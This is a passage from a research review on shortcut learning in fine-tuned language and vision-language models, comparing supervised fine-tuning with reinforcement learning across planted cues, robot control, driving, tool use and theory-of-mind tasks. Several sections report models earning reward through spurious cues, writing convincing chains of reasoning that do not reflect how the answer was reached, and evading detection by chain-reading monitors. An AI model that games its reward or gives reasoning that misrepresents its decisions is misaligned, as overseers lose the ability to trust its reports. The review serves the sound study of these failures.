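Developers can use VETO without identifying the cue, but they must know which part of the input contains it. A smile is in the video, so there is no reason to expect a projection based on text to protect against the smile shortcut. VETO also blocks any valid new use of the text along the removed directions. Shin and colleagues tested it only with LoRA and multiple-choice questions.

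### Varying the strength of a cue

Planting a cue in the training data tests cause and effect more directly. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to label sentences as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the training sentences, Singh put the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case, but kept the words that determine the right label. The other sentences stayed unchanged.

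When trained without a planted cue, Llama scored 93.2% on unaltered test sentences and Gemma scored 91.8%. When 99% of the training sentences carried the cue, the scores fell to 49.0% and 60.2%. The effect was smaller when fewer training sentences carried the cue. At 95%, Llama scored 17.8 points lower on unaltered sentences than on sentences with the cue, compared with 51 points lower at 99%.

The amount of data may be part of the reason. These runs used only 2,000 training sentences, so when 99% contained the cue, just 20 lacked it. With 10,000 sentences and the same ratio, about 100 lacked the cue, and Llama scored 69.6%. Gemma hardly benefited, scoring 61.2%.

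A different cue produced a smaller gap. When "Speaker 1:" marked positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" marked negative ones, the gap at 99% was 30 points for Llama and 15 for Gemma, compared with 51 and 39 for capitals. Singh attributes the difference to how the models represent the cues. Simple classifiers could detect either cue from the models' activations, but the direction for capitals was more closely aligned with the direction for sentiment.

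Prior associations might produce such an alignment. People often use capital letters to show shouting, so a pretrained model may already associate them with anger, while a speaker's number has no obvious link to sentiment. Capitals would then be a stereotyped shortcut, but Singh did not test putting them on the positive sentences instead.

There may be a simpler explanation. The standard release of this dataset, SST-2, is already in lower case. If Singh used that release, every "unaltered" test sentence still had the lower-case cue for "positive", so a model that followed the cue would label them all "positive" and score about 50%. The speaker-prefix cue would not have this problem, because unaltered sentences have no prefix.

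Singh also varied a natural cue, the word overlap in MNLI. When 99% of the training pairs followed the overlap rule, Llama scored 95.8% on pairs that followed it and 81.1% on a balanced test. The damage was smaller than with capitals, but this cue needed no artificial formatting. Singh's proposed remedy, which penalises alignment between the two directions, raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it worked. Such uniformity is surprising across different models and tasks, so the results from the untreated models are safer evidence.

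### Robots with crossed cues and instructions

*When Listening Becomes Easier* studies models trained by behavioural cloning, the robotic counterpart of SFT. Its test with swapped camera viewpoints measures both whether the robot carries out the instruction and whether it attempts the task that the viewpoint suggests.

| Model | Success, familiar pairing | Success, swapped pairing | Followed the viewpoint, swapped pairing |
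|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

The test combined familiar instructions and viewpoints in new ways. π0 consistently carried out the wrong task, as we would expect if it had learned a shortcut. Its low success rate alone would not have been enough to show this, because the new combinations could have simply confused the model. SmolVLA also failed 90% of the time, but it never followed the viewpoint. Only the last column distinguishes its failures from those of π0.

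SmolVLA's resistance to shortcuts also depended on the cue. In the physical robot tests, cup colour matched the task during training, but SmolVLA never followed the colour when the researchers swapped it. When the background also matched the task during training, SmolVLA followed the cues in 27.5% of trials. A variant with an older vision-language model followed them in 17.5% of trials with colour alone and 100% with both cues. Each condition used one trained model, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

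The researchers also masked parts of the models' attention to trace where the cue took effect. In early layers, visual information shifted the planned movement towards the cue. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this shift. In models prone to the shortcut, the correction was weak or even in the wrong direction.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features, and trains the visual part of the model to make this hard. The task can still be recovered from the image, but the signal keeps changing during training, so the instruction becomes the more stable cue. With task scrubbing, π0 succeeded in 48% of swapped trials and never followed the viewpoint. In one of three runs with π0.5, however, the robot still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. The researchers chose how strongly to apply the remedy partly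 by its results on swapped pairings, which a developer might not have. Every experiment used only two tasks at a time.

### Causal questions and driving

Driving models often produce an explanation along with a planned path, but the two may depend on different evidence. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general vision-language models on 7,285 questions about real traffic scenes. The questions distinguish objects that affect the car, such as a green light, from objects that are only visible, such as a car parked out of the way.

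Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had a correlation of only −0.1 with path error, which measures how far the planned path was from the real one. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error but ranked seventh on the questions. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly −0.6 to +0.5. A weak correlation also doesn't show that the models drive by shortcuts, because a model might use the right evidence for driving and still be bad at answering questions about it.

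Four of the driving models share a language model with one of the general models, and they scored between 2.3 and 33.7 points lower on the questions than their general counterparts. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because some of the driving models were also trained with reinforcement learning. Chembu and colleagues also counted unreadable answers as wrong, so some of the loss may come from driving models being worse at answering in the requested format. On average, the driving models did worse on questions about irrelevant objects than on those about relevant ones, while the general models showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that driving training made models more likely to treat a conspicuous object as a cause.

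Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned models on accident videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then hid the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background. People changed their decisions most often when the cause was hidden, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed its decisions about equally often in all three cases (45.7% for the cause, 45.7% for an irrelevant object and 45.8% for part of the background).

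These decisions did not depend selectively on the cause, but the equal rates don't show which cue, if any, the model used instead. The high rate for background masking suggests that the masks themselves, or randomness in the model's answers, changed many decisions and could have hidden a small effect of the cause. Without results from before fine-tuning, we also can't tell whether SFT created the problem.

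Oh and Lee also trained versions whose targets included counterfactual reasoning about how the accident could have been avoided. This made the model more cautious, raising the share of decisions to stop or slow down on videos without accidents from 25% to 69%. But the model still changed its decisions about as often for irrelevant objects (54.6%) as for the cause of the accident (52.4%).

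## Shortcuts learned in reinforcement learning, with and without written reasoning

Experiments that plant a cue during RLVR can test whether a model that has to describe the evidence before it answers also uses that evidence.

### Planted text in image rating

*Of Chains and Gains* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to rate image quality. The model wrote its reasoning and then a rating, and it earned the reward if the rating was close enough to the average score from human viewers.

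The researchers added a line of text to the prompt without changing the pictures. They tried four kinds of text, each in two versions: an arbitrary letter (A or B), a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source, an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, and a neutral sentence that appeared eight times or once. In correlated training, one version appeared with highly rated pictures and the other with poorly rated ones, on about 90% of the training set. The control run used the same pictures in the same order but shuffled the text so that it did not predict the ratings.

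The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ratings and the viewers' (1 means the same order, 0 no relation, −1 the opposite order). The last column shows how many points higher the model rated the same picture when the text switched to the version that went with good pictures.

| Cue | Model | Aligned | Independent | Reversed | Removed | Rating shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | Base | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.618 | 0.613 | −0.013 |
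| | Correlated | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.108 |
| | Control | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.818 | −0.004 |
| Source description | Base | 0.727 | 0.571 | 0.407 | 0.613 | 0.235 |
| | Correlated | 0.881 | 0.550 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.360 |
| | Control | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.821 | 0.006 |
| Preliminary rating | Base | 0.823 | 0.352 | −0.315 | 0.613 | 0.820 |
| | Correlated | 0.878 | 0.521 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.372 |
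| | Control | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.007 |
| Text length | Base | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.613 | −0.034 |
| | Correlated | 0.891 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.587 |
| | Control | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.823 | −0.009 |

Every model trained with the correlation was more accurate than its control when the cue was aligned and less accurate when the cue was reversed, so its extra accuracy came from the text. On an ordinary test set with the same correlation, that extra accuracy would have looked like better judgment of pictures.

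With source descriptions, the correlation dropped from 0.881 to −0.027. The model still needed the pictures to rank them within each group, because the text had only two versions. Under reversal, the text and the picture pushed the rating in opposite directions, and their effects roughly cancelled out.

The "removed" column shows how much each model had learned about the pictures themselves. Models trained with the letter or the repeated sentence did as well as their controls. Models trained with source descriptions scored 0.781 and those trained with preliminary ratings scored 0.760, compared with about 0.82 for the controls and 0.613 for the base model. They therefore improved on the base model by roughly a fifth and three tenths less than the controls did. Gradient starvation would produce this result, but the models may also have done worse because the text they were trained with was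 missing.

These two cues also come closest to a stereotyped shortcut, because the base model already responded to both. Correlated training raised the model's sensitivity to the source description from 0.235 to 1.360 points, while shuffled training cut it to 0.006. Sensitivity to the preliminary rating followed the same pattern. Training therefore amplifies an earlier association if the cue helps to earn the reward, and can nearly erase it if the cue doesn't predict the reward.

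The two meaningless cues produced smaller shifts, as we would expect if earlier associations make a cue easier to adopt. But the repeated sentence had over five times the effect of the letter, so a cue may also be easier to adopt if it is more noticeable. The researchers did not train a model on the opposite pairing, which would have isolated the effect of the earlier association, and they trained only one model per condition.

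Accuracy under reversal can mislead if it is the only measure. Training increased the correlated model's reliance on the preliminary ratings from 0.820 to 1.372 points, yet with those ratings reversed it scored −0.011, higher than the base model's −0.315. It scored higher only because it had also become much better at judging pictures.

### Needless web searches

A shortcut can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, where a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code helps. The model could call either tool, and GRPO rewarded only a correct final answer. In each run, they added one piece of text to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. The added text then predicted the useful tool as well as the question's content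 did, as in case A.

They tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the added text. The table shows how often it searched the web.

| Text added to factual questions in training | DeepMath: with / without the text | GSM8K: with / without the text |
|---|---|---|
| A tag naming a web index as the source | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| An instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |
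| A tag reading "reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |

The largest difference was 39.2 percentage points, for the web-index tag on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Models trained without any added text showed a difference of at most 1.8 points. Accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it, so checking final answers would hardly have revealed the searches. The instruction about tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K.

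The opposite arrangement had little effect. When the mathematics problems in training came with programming-related text, such as a Python notebook header, that text didn't make the model run noticeably more Python on factual questions than a model trained without it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. A policy-gradient update can tie a tag to a tool only while it strengthens the use of that tool, and the model learned little about using Python.

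Another possible explanation was that the programming text was a poor cue. To test this, the researchers swapped the texts between the two tasks. Pairing programming text with factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Pairing search-related text with mathematics problems produced no meaningful increase in Python calls. A strong shortcut thus required both a tool that the model was learning to use and a cue that already suggested that tool. The second requirement matches the argument's fourth premise, since the model must have learned from earlier text that web indexes relate to searching. The evidence for the first requirement is weaker because it rests on one comparison between two tasks that differ in many ways besides the model's competence.

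The strength of the correlation mattered as well. The researchers varied how often the instruction about tags went with factual questions rather than mathematics problems:

| Share of instructions on factual questions | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
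| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but it comes from a single cue and one short run of 30 training steps per setting. Other cues may have a different threshold or none.

To remove the shortcut, the researchers subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that another model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. The difference between problems with and without the text then fell to 0.3 points or less for all three cues, and accuracy on GSM8K with the text present rose to about 92%. The judge receives the question, the tool and its input, so it adds information that a check of the final answer leaves out. The reported results with this reward cover only mathematics tests, where the right number of searches is close to zero, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would do equally well.

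### Rewards that don't require looking

Ordinary training questions can also let a model earn the reward without using the evidence. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on geometry problems but replaced every picture with a plain grey one. When they tested the models with the real pictures, a 3-billion-parameter model had gained 52% as much accuracy as one trained on real pictures, and a 7-billion-parameter model had gained 78% as much. Much of the smaller model's improvement therefore did not depend on seeing the pictures during training. The model still needed them at test time, though, because its improvement nearly disappeared when the researchers removed them.

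Training with the real pictures didn't guarantee better vision either. In two long runs, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but the models got worse at finding a named point in a diagram and reading its coordinate. Their score on pairs of such diagrams fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Ye and colleagues then built a task that a model can't solve without seeing the diagram. Each question asks for a coordinate of a point that the model must first find, such as the lowest one. Many of the diagrams are paired with a copy in which that point has moved, so the same question has a different answer. Without pictures, the 7-billion-parameter base model got 0.3% of the training questions right. After 100 steps of ordinary GRPO, its accuracy on new and more crowded diagrams rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. When the researchers compared ordinary training with training on grey pictures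 after 30 steps, the grey pictures had given essentially no improvement.

A further run used the same pictures, reward and amount of training, but added a caption that gave away the answer. The model's improvement shrank by nearly two thirds. The evidence was still available in every training example, but the model learned much less from it when it could earn the same reward more easily by using the caption.

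Models that take both sound and visual input can have a similar shortcut, answering questions about sound from the picture. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format increased the influence of the picture about twice as much as the influence of the sound. But after a separate repair suppressed the shortcut, it stayed suppressed through 8,274 further steps of GRPO, while accuracy on a test of people's intentions improved. The number of groups of related questions about sound that showed a strong shortcut fell from 44 of 65 before the repair to 6 at the end. We'd expect this if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, because the repaired model started these steps with the shortcut suppressed.

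Writing out the reasoning doesn't prevent such failures. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, often answered visual questions correctly without the picture. It sometimes cited made-up measurements in its reasoning.

### Swapped, scrambled and transplanted reasoning

The image-rating models wrote reasoning before every rating and still learned the planted shortcuts. *Of Chains and Gains* tested what the reasoning contributed by changing the chain of thought while keeping the picture fixed, using models trained without planted cues. The first test replaced each chain with one that the same model had written for a different picture. In this table, the trained models are those that GRPO rewarded for ratings close to the viewers' average.

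| Model | Correlation with true quality, own chain | Same, with the other picture's chain | Correlation with the *other* picture's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| Trained, 7B | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Base, 32B | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| Trained, 32B | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

When given a chain of reasoning about a different picture, both base models rated the picture described in the text and almost ignored the one they were shown. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly rated the actual picture, while the 32-billion-parameter model still followed the text more than the picture, though less completely than before. The swap barely affected another 7-billion-parameter model, which had been rewarded for putting pictures in the right order (0.931 with its own chain and 0.920 with the swapped one).

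Removing the content of the reasoning chain had surprisingly little effect. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler of the same length or shuffled its words, the trained models' correlations fell by at most 0.013. The base models did slightly better with filler in three of four comparisons. So a base model follows a misleading description but can rate the picture about as well without any description.

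They also swapped chains between the base and trained models for the same picture. At 7 billion parameters, the base model's correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.876 with the trained model's chains, and the trained model still reached 0.879 with the base model's chains. Either the trained model or its chains were therefore enough for most of the improvement. At 32 billion, the trained model's chains raised the base model's correlation from 0.576 to 0.792, but the base model's chains lowered the trained model's correlation from 0.819 to 0.659. More of the improvement therefore depended on the chains at the larger size. The researchers tested only two sizes, so they can't establish that larger models generally rely more on their chains.

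Training thus made the chains more useful and, at least at 7 billion parameters, made the ratings depend on them less. That isn't necessarily bad, because a rating that comes straight from the picture uses the causal evidence even if it bypasses the text. An experiment that changes only the chain doesn't test whether the model uses that evidence.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* defines a measure for each of two properties of a chain. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), measures how much the model's answer depends on the chain. The researchers cut the chain after each of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to its eventual answer after $k$ tokens, then

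$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Each one here has only two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. If the model gives that answer the same probability from the first token to the last, CIR is zero.

CIR also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose the second half of a chain makes a model 95% confident in its answer. If its confidence started near 0%, on an open question, CIR is about 0.30 with natural logarithms. If its confidence started at 50%, on a question with two answers, CIR is only about 0.07. A low CIR is therefore weaker evidence that the chain has little effect on the answer when the question is one like "friendly or unfriendly?". The researchers reduced this problem by favouring tasks with more than two possible answers.

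The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns what an outside reader can learn from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, first from the chain alone and then from the chain and the question together. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. A chain can score 1 with steps missing, but chains that regularly score 0 give a reader very little information.

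The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks with RLVR. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Initial values predicted final ones fairly well, so if the written reasoning had little effect on the answers before training, it rarely had much effect afterward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally rose for a 7-billion-parameter model. In an extreme case, after training on a number puzzle, Llama-3.2-3B wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt, before its answer.

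The first remedy is a small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. On eight of the tasks where both scores had been close to zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked solutions, leaving the final answers out of the training target.

| Worked solutions used | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
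| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy also improved, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The second remedy needs no worked solutions and adds CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its SR by repeating the question in its chain, but SR still rose when the researchers deleted the repetitions before scoring. The added reward didn't improve accuracy on tasks where the base model almost never succeeded.

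Both remedies can make the answer depend on the chain of reasoning, but neither checks whether the chain depends on the evidence. A chain that infers "friendly" from the smile could score well on both measures, so rewarding CIR or SR does not train the model to rely on tone rather than smiles.

Chains sometimes become more informative without being rewarded for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, planted hints in questions and asked another model to judge from the chain whether a hint had influenced the answer. They scored the chains from 0 to 1 by multiplying the judge's accuracy on influenced answers by its accuracy on the rest. During the first 300 steps of RLVR, this score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 to +0.09. Training on instruction-following tasks or a wide mixture of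 tasks helped most. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more predictable outputs and more attention to the prompt. They found no sign that the answers relied more on the reasoning after training.

### Answers settled early

If a model answers from a shortcut, it may settle on the answer before it has written much of its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) introduced TRACE, a test based on this idea, which cuts off the model's reasoning at various points and measures how early the model can earn the reward.

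Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, developed a faster version. They trained small models with GRPO on mathematics problems whose index number was secretly the correct answer, and on programming questions with the solution at the top of the prompt. They counted an output as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. After each step of reasoning, they forced the model to begin its answer and measured how concentrated its next-token predictions were. These predictions were often concentrated from the start in shortcut outputs, but became concentrated gradually in the others.

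The table compares how well three methods detect these shortcuts in Qwen2.5-3B. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Mathematics (F1) | Programming (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the chain | 0.622 | 0.384 |
| TRACE | 0.902 | 0.658 |
| Concentration of predictions | 0.904 | 0.748 |

The written reasoning often looked sound, so reading it was a poor way to detect shortcuts. Asking the models how confident they were was also unreliable, because they often reported *less* confidence in shortcut answers. Among the mathematics responses that reward models accepted, the share with faithful reasoning was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share with correct answers. Training on such a reward model's scores could therefore strengthen shortcuts that come with convincing explanations.

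But early confidence doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because a model may already know the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their internal activations. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes were accurate near the start of the chain, long before a reader could tell which answer was coming. On the much harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes began near chance and improved as the models reasoned. Stopping the reasoning once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Among DeepSeek models of different sizes, the larger ones generally settled on an answer earlier on MMLU. A developer looking for shortcuts therefore needs to compare how early a model settles with how hard the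 question is for that model.

The answer can also become stable partway through the written reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. The steps before that point may still have affected the answer.

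A model's choice to call a tool can come before any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written a word. Changing the activations along the direction that represented this decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice. The needless searches in the tool-use study could have started the same way, although nobody examined those models' activations.

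These experiments don't show which feature of the question determined the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) comes closer, using tasks in which surface features suggest a wrong answer without a planted hint. The model settled on that answer before reasoning and kept it even when its reasoning mentioned the decisive fact. A model could likewise write that a man's words are mocking and still answer "friendly" because he smiled.

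### When the chain carries the answer

Task difficulty seems to matter most. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the final answer was wrong. For Gemma-2-9B, errors spread in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K (where its normal accuracy was 86.5%), 22.3% on MMLU (74.8%) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (57.9%).

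Differences between the inserted errors don't explain the pattern, because wrong numbers spread in 64.5% of continuations on the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Errors generally spread less often in a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which Jia and Mu attribute to a habit of checking that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. A model may therefore ignore an inserted error either because its written reasoning doesn't affect its answer or because it checks that reasoning carefully, and the final answer alone doesn't show which.

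A more direct test is to train a model without written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* repeated its RLVR runs with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended low, this model was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one that wrote chains, but it was 18 points less accurate on tasks where either measure had ended high. Reasoning became more important during training on the MATH dataset's hardest problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

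Even there, a chain of reasoning that leads to the correct answer can be wrong. One of the MATH problems asks for the area of the region between $y = |x|$ and $y = 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and an area of 4.5. The trained model's chain instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which also has an area of 4.5.

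Judging whether somebody is friendly takes few steps, and it is even easier when the person is smiling. A model that has learned the shortcut has little need for written reasoning on such questions. Zhong and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions that could be answered with a shortcut lowered the logical consistency of a model's reasoning from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10.

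## Whether reinforcement learning resists shortcuts better than supervised fine-tuning

The equal-score argument does not distinguish between SFT and RLVR, but many researchers think the two methods generalise differently. They often summarise this view with the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), which compared the methods on two tasks.

In GeneralPoints, a model must write an equation that makes 24 from the values of four playing cards. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In V-IRL, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Other tests kept the rules the same but changed what the model saw, from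 black suits to red ones or from New York to other cities.

Chu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows results on the changed tasks. For the navigation tests with new rules, the figures are the share of correct steps.

| Change | Task | Start | More SFT | RL |
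|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New rule | Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New rule | Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New rule | Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New appearance | Cards, as images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New appearance | Navigation, with images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. But the card game with a new rule has the structure of case A. Face cards were worth 10 in every training prompt, so a model that reads the rule and a model that always uses 10 earn the same reward. The reward therefore can't have taught the model to read the rule. More likely, the model could already read it, and RL disturbed this ability less than SFT did. Consistent with this, RL could not restore the ability in a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT,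 and the model kept applying the training rule.

The improvement on the card game also depended on feedback from an automatic checker, which the model could use to revise its answer. RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

### What SFT loses and RL restores

A low score under a new rule could mean that the model is confused or that it is following the old rule. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, told these apart with "fake environments", in which the prompt gives a new rule but the scoring still uses the old one. In one task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models learned the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompt required numbers instead, but the fake environment accepted only the old words.

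After SFT on answers alone, success in the fake version of Sokoban closely tracked success on the original task, so the models were ignoring the new instruction. The same happened with a Llama model on GeneralPoints, while a Qwen model kept some ability to follow the new card values. Early in training, most answers still followed the new instructions, but the models stopped following the rule because it never varied in training. Lin and colleagues largely fixed this by varying the rule in the training prompts, so the failure is not inevitable with SFT.

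Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked this decline across checkpoints. On GeneralPoints, a Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then fell, even as its test loss on familiar questions kept improving. RL after SFT recovered much of the lost accuracy but never exceeded the peak. The original comparison had started RL from a checkpoint well past that peak, which made RL look like a source of new ability.

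The recovery worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model got roughly 40% to 80% of familiar questions right. Outside that range, the rewards were too lopsided for stable learning. RL still has practical value, because a developer who has only familiar test data can't tell where the peak is.

Jin and colleagues also point out that several equations may solve the same hand in the card game. SFT lowers the probability of correct equations that don't appear in its data, while RL rewards any correct equation. RL would mostly lose this advantage on a question like "friendly or unfriendly?", which has only one right answer.

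### Transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions from a larger model, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, using a reward for correct answers. Average accuracy on mathematics rose from 27.7% to 49.8% with SFT and to 53.8% with RL. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering conversational questions, the average was 45.7% before training. It fell to 21.1% after SFT but rose to 53.2% after RL.

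The SFT model may have scored lower partly because it failed to answer in the expected form. On HaluEval, where the model gives yes-or-no judgements about made-up content, its score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below what guessing would score.

The amount of data may also explain RL's advantage. SFT often uses one solution per question, while GRPO trains on a group of samples. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, controlled for this difference by giving SFT more solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning questions, where RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on general reasoning. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It matched RL when the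 researchers added about 98,000 incorrect solutions, perhaps because many of those still contained sound steps.

The best SFT model did better than the RL-trained model. Its training data came 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. SFT can therefore pass on what a model learns through RL, but a developer following this recipe still has to run RL first.

These are all tests of new topics, though, so they are only weak evidence about shortcuts.

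### Theory of mind, with and without shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues address the question more directly. They trained the same Qwen2.5 models in three ways: SFT on answers alone, GRPO with written reasoning, and GRPO with a prompt to answer directly. They did this on data with known shortcuts and on data that had passed an audit.

For the audit, the researchers gave a language model a small sample of labelled questions from each dataset and had it propose rules that might give the right answers without any reasoning about minds. They turned each rule into a simple program and ran it on other questions from the dataset. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it was statistically significant and scored at least 20 percentage points above both random guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted which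 option was right.

Four of the eight datasets failed. In one, ExploreToM, 58% of the questions ask which room somebody or something is in. Naming the only room in the story, or the most prominent one, is right for 98% of these questions. Most of the other questions ask about containers, and naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, the two rules give the right answer to 87% of the dataset's questions, and neither requires keeping track of what any character knows.

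The researchers trained models on ExploreToM and then tested them on Hi-ToM, a set of questions about nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another character thinks.

| Training | ExploreToM, 3B model | ExploreToM, 7B model | Hi-ToM, 3B model | Hi-ToM, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 62.0% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| SFT | 96.4% | 95.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| RL with reasoning | 93.2% | 94.3% | 31.3% | 35.3% |
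| RL without reasoning | 95.8% | 96.1% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

On Hi-ToM, all the trained models did worse than the untrained ones, by 6 to 10 points, and the three methods were within 1.3 points of each other. Hi-ToM isn't an ideal test, since it also failed the audit, where 95% of its questions could be answered with a simple rule about where an object was when a certain character left. The drop therefore shows that what the models learned on ExploreToM didn't carry over, but not exactly which rules they learned.

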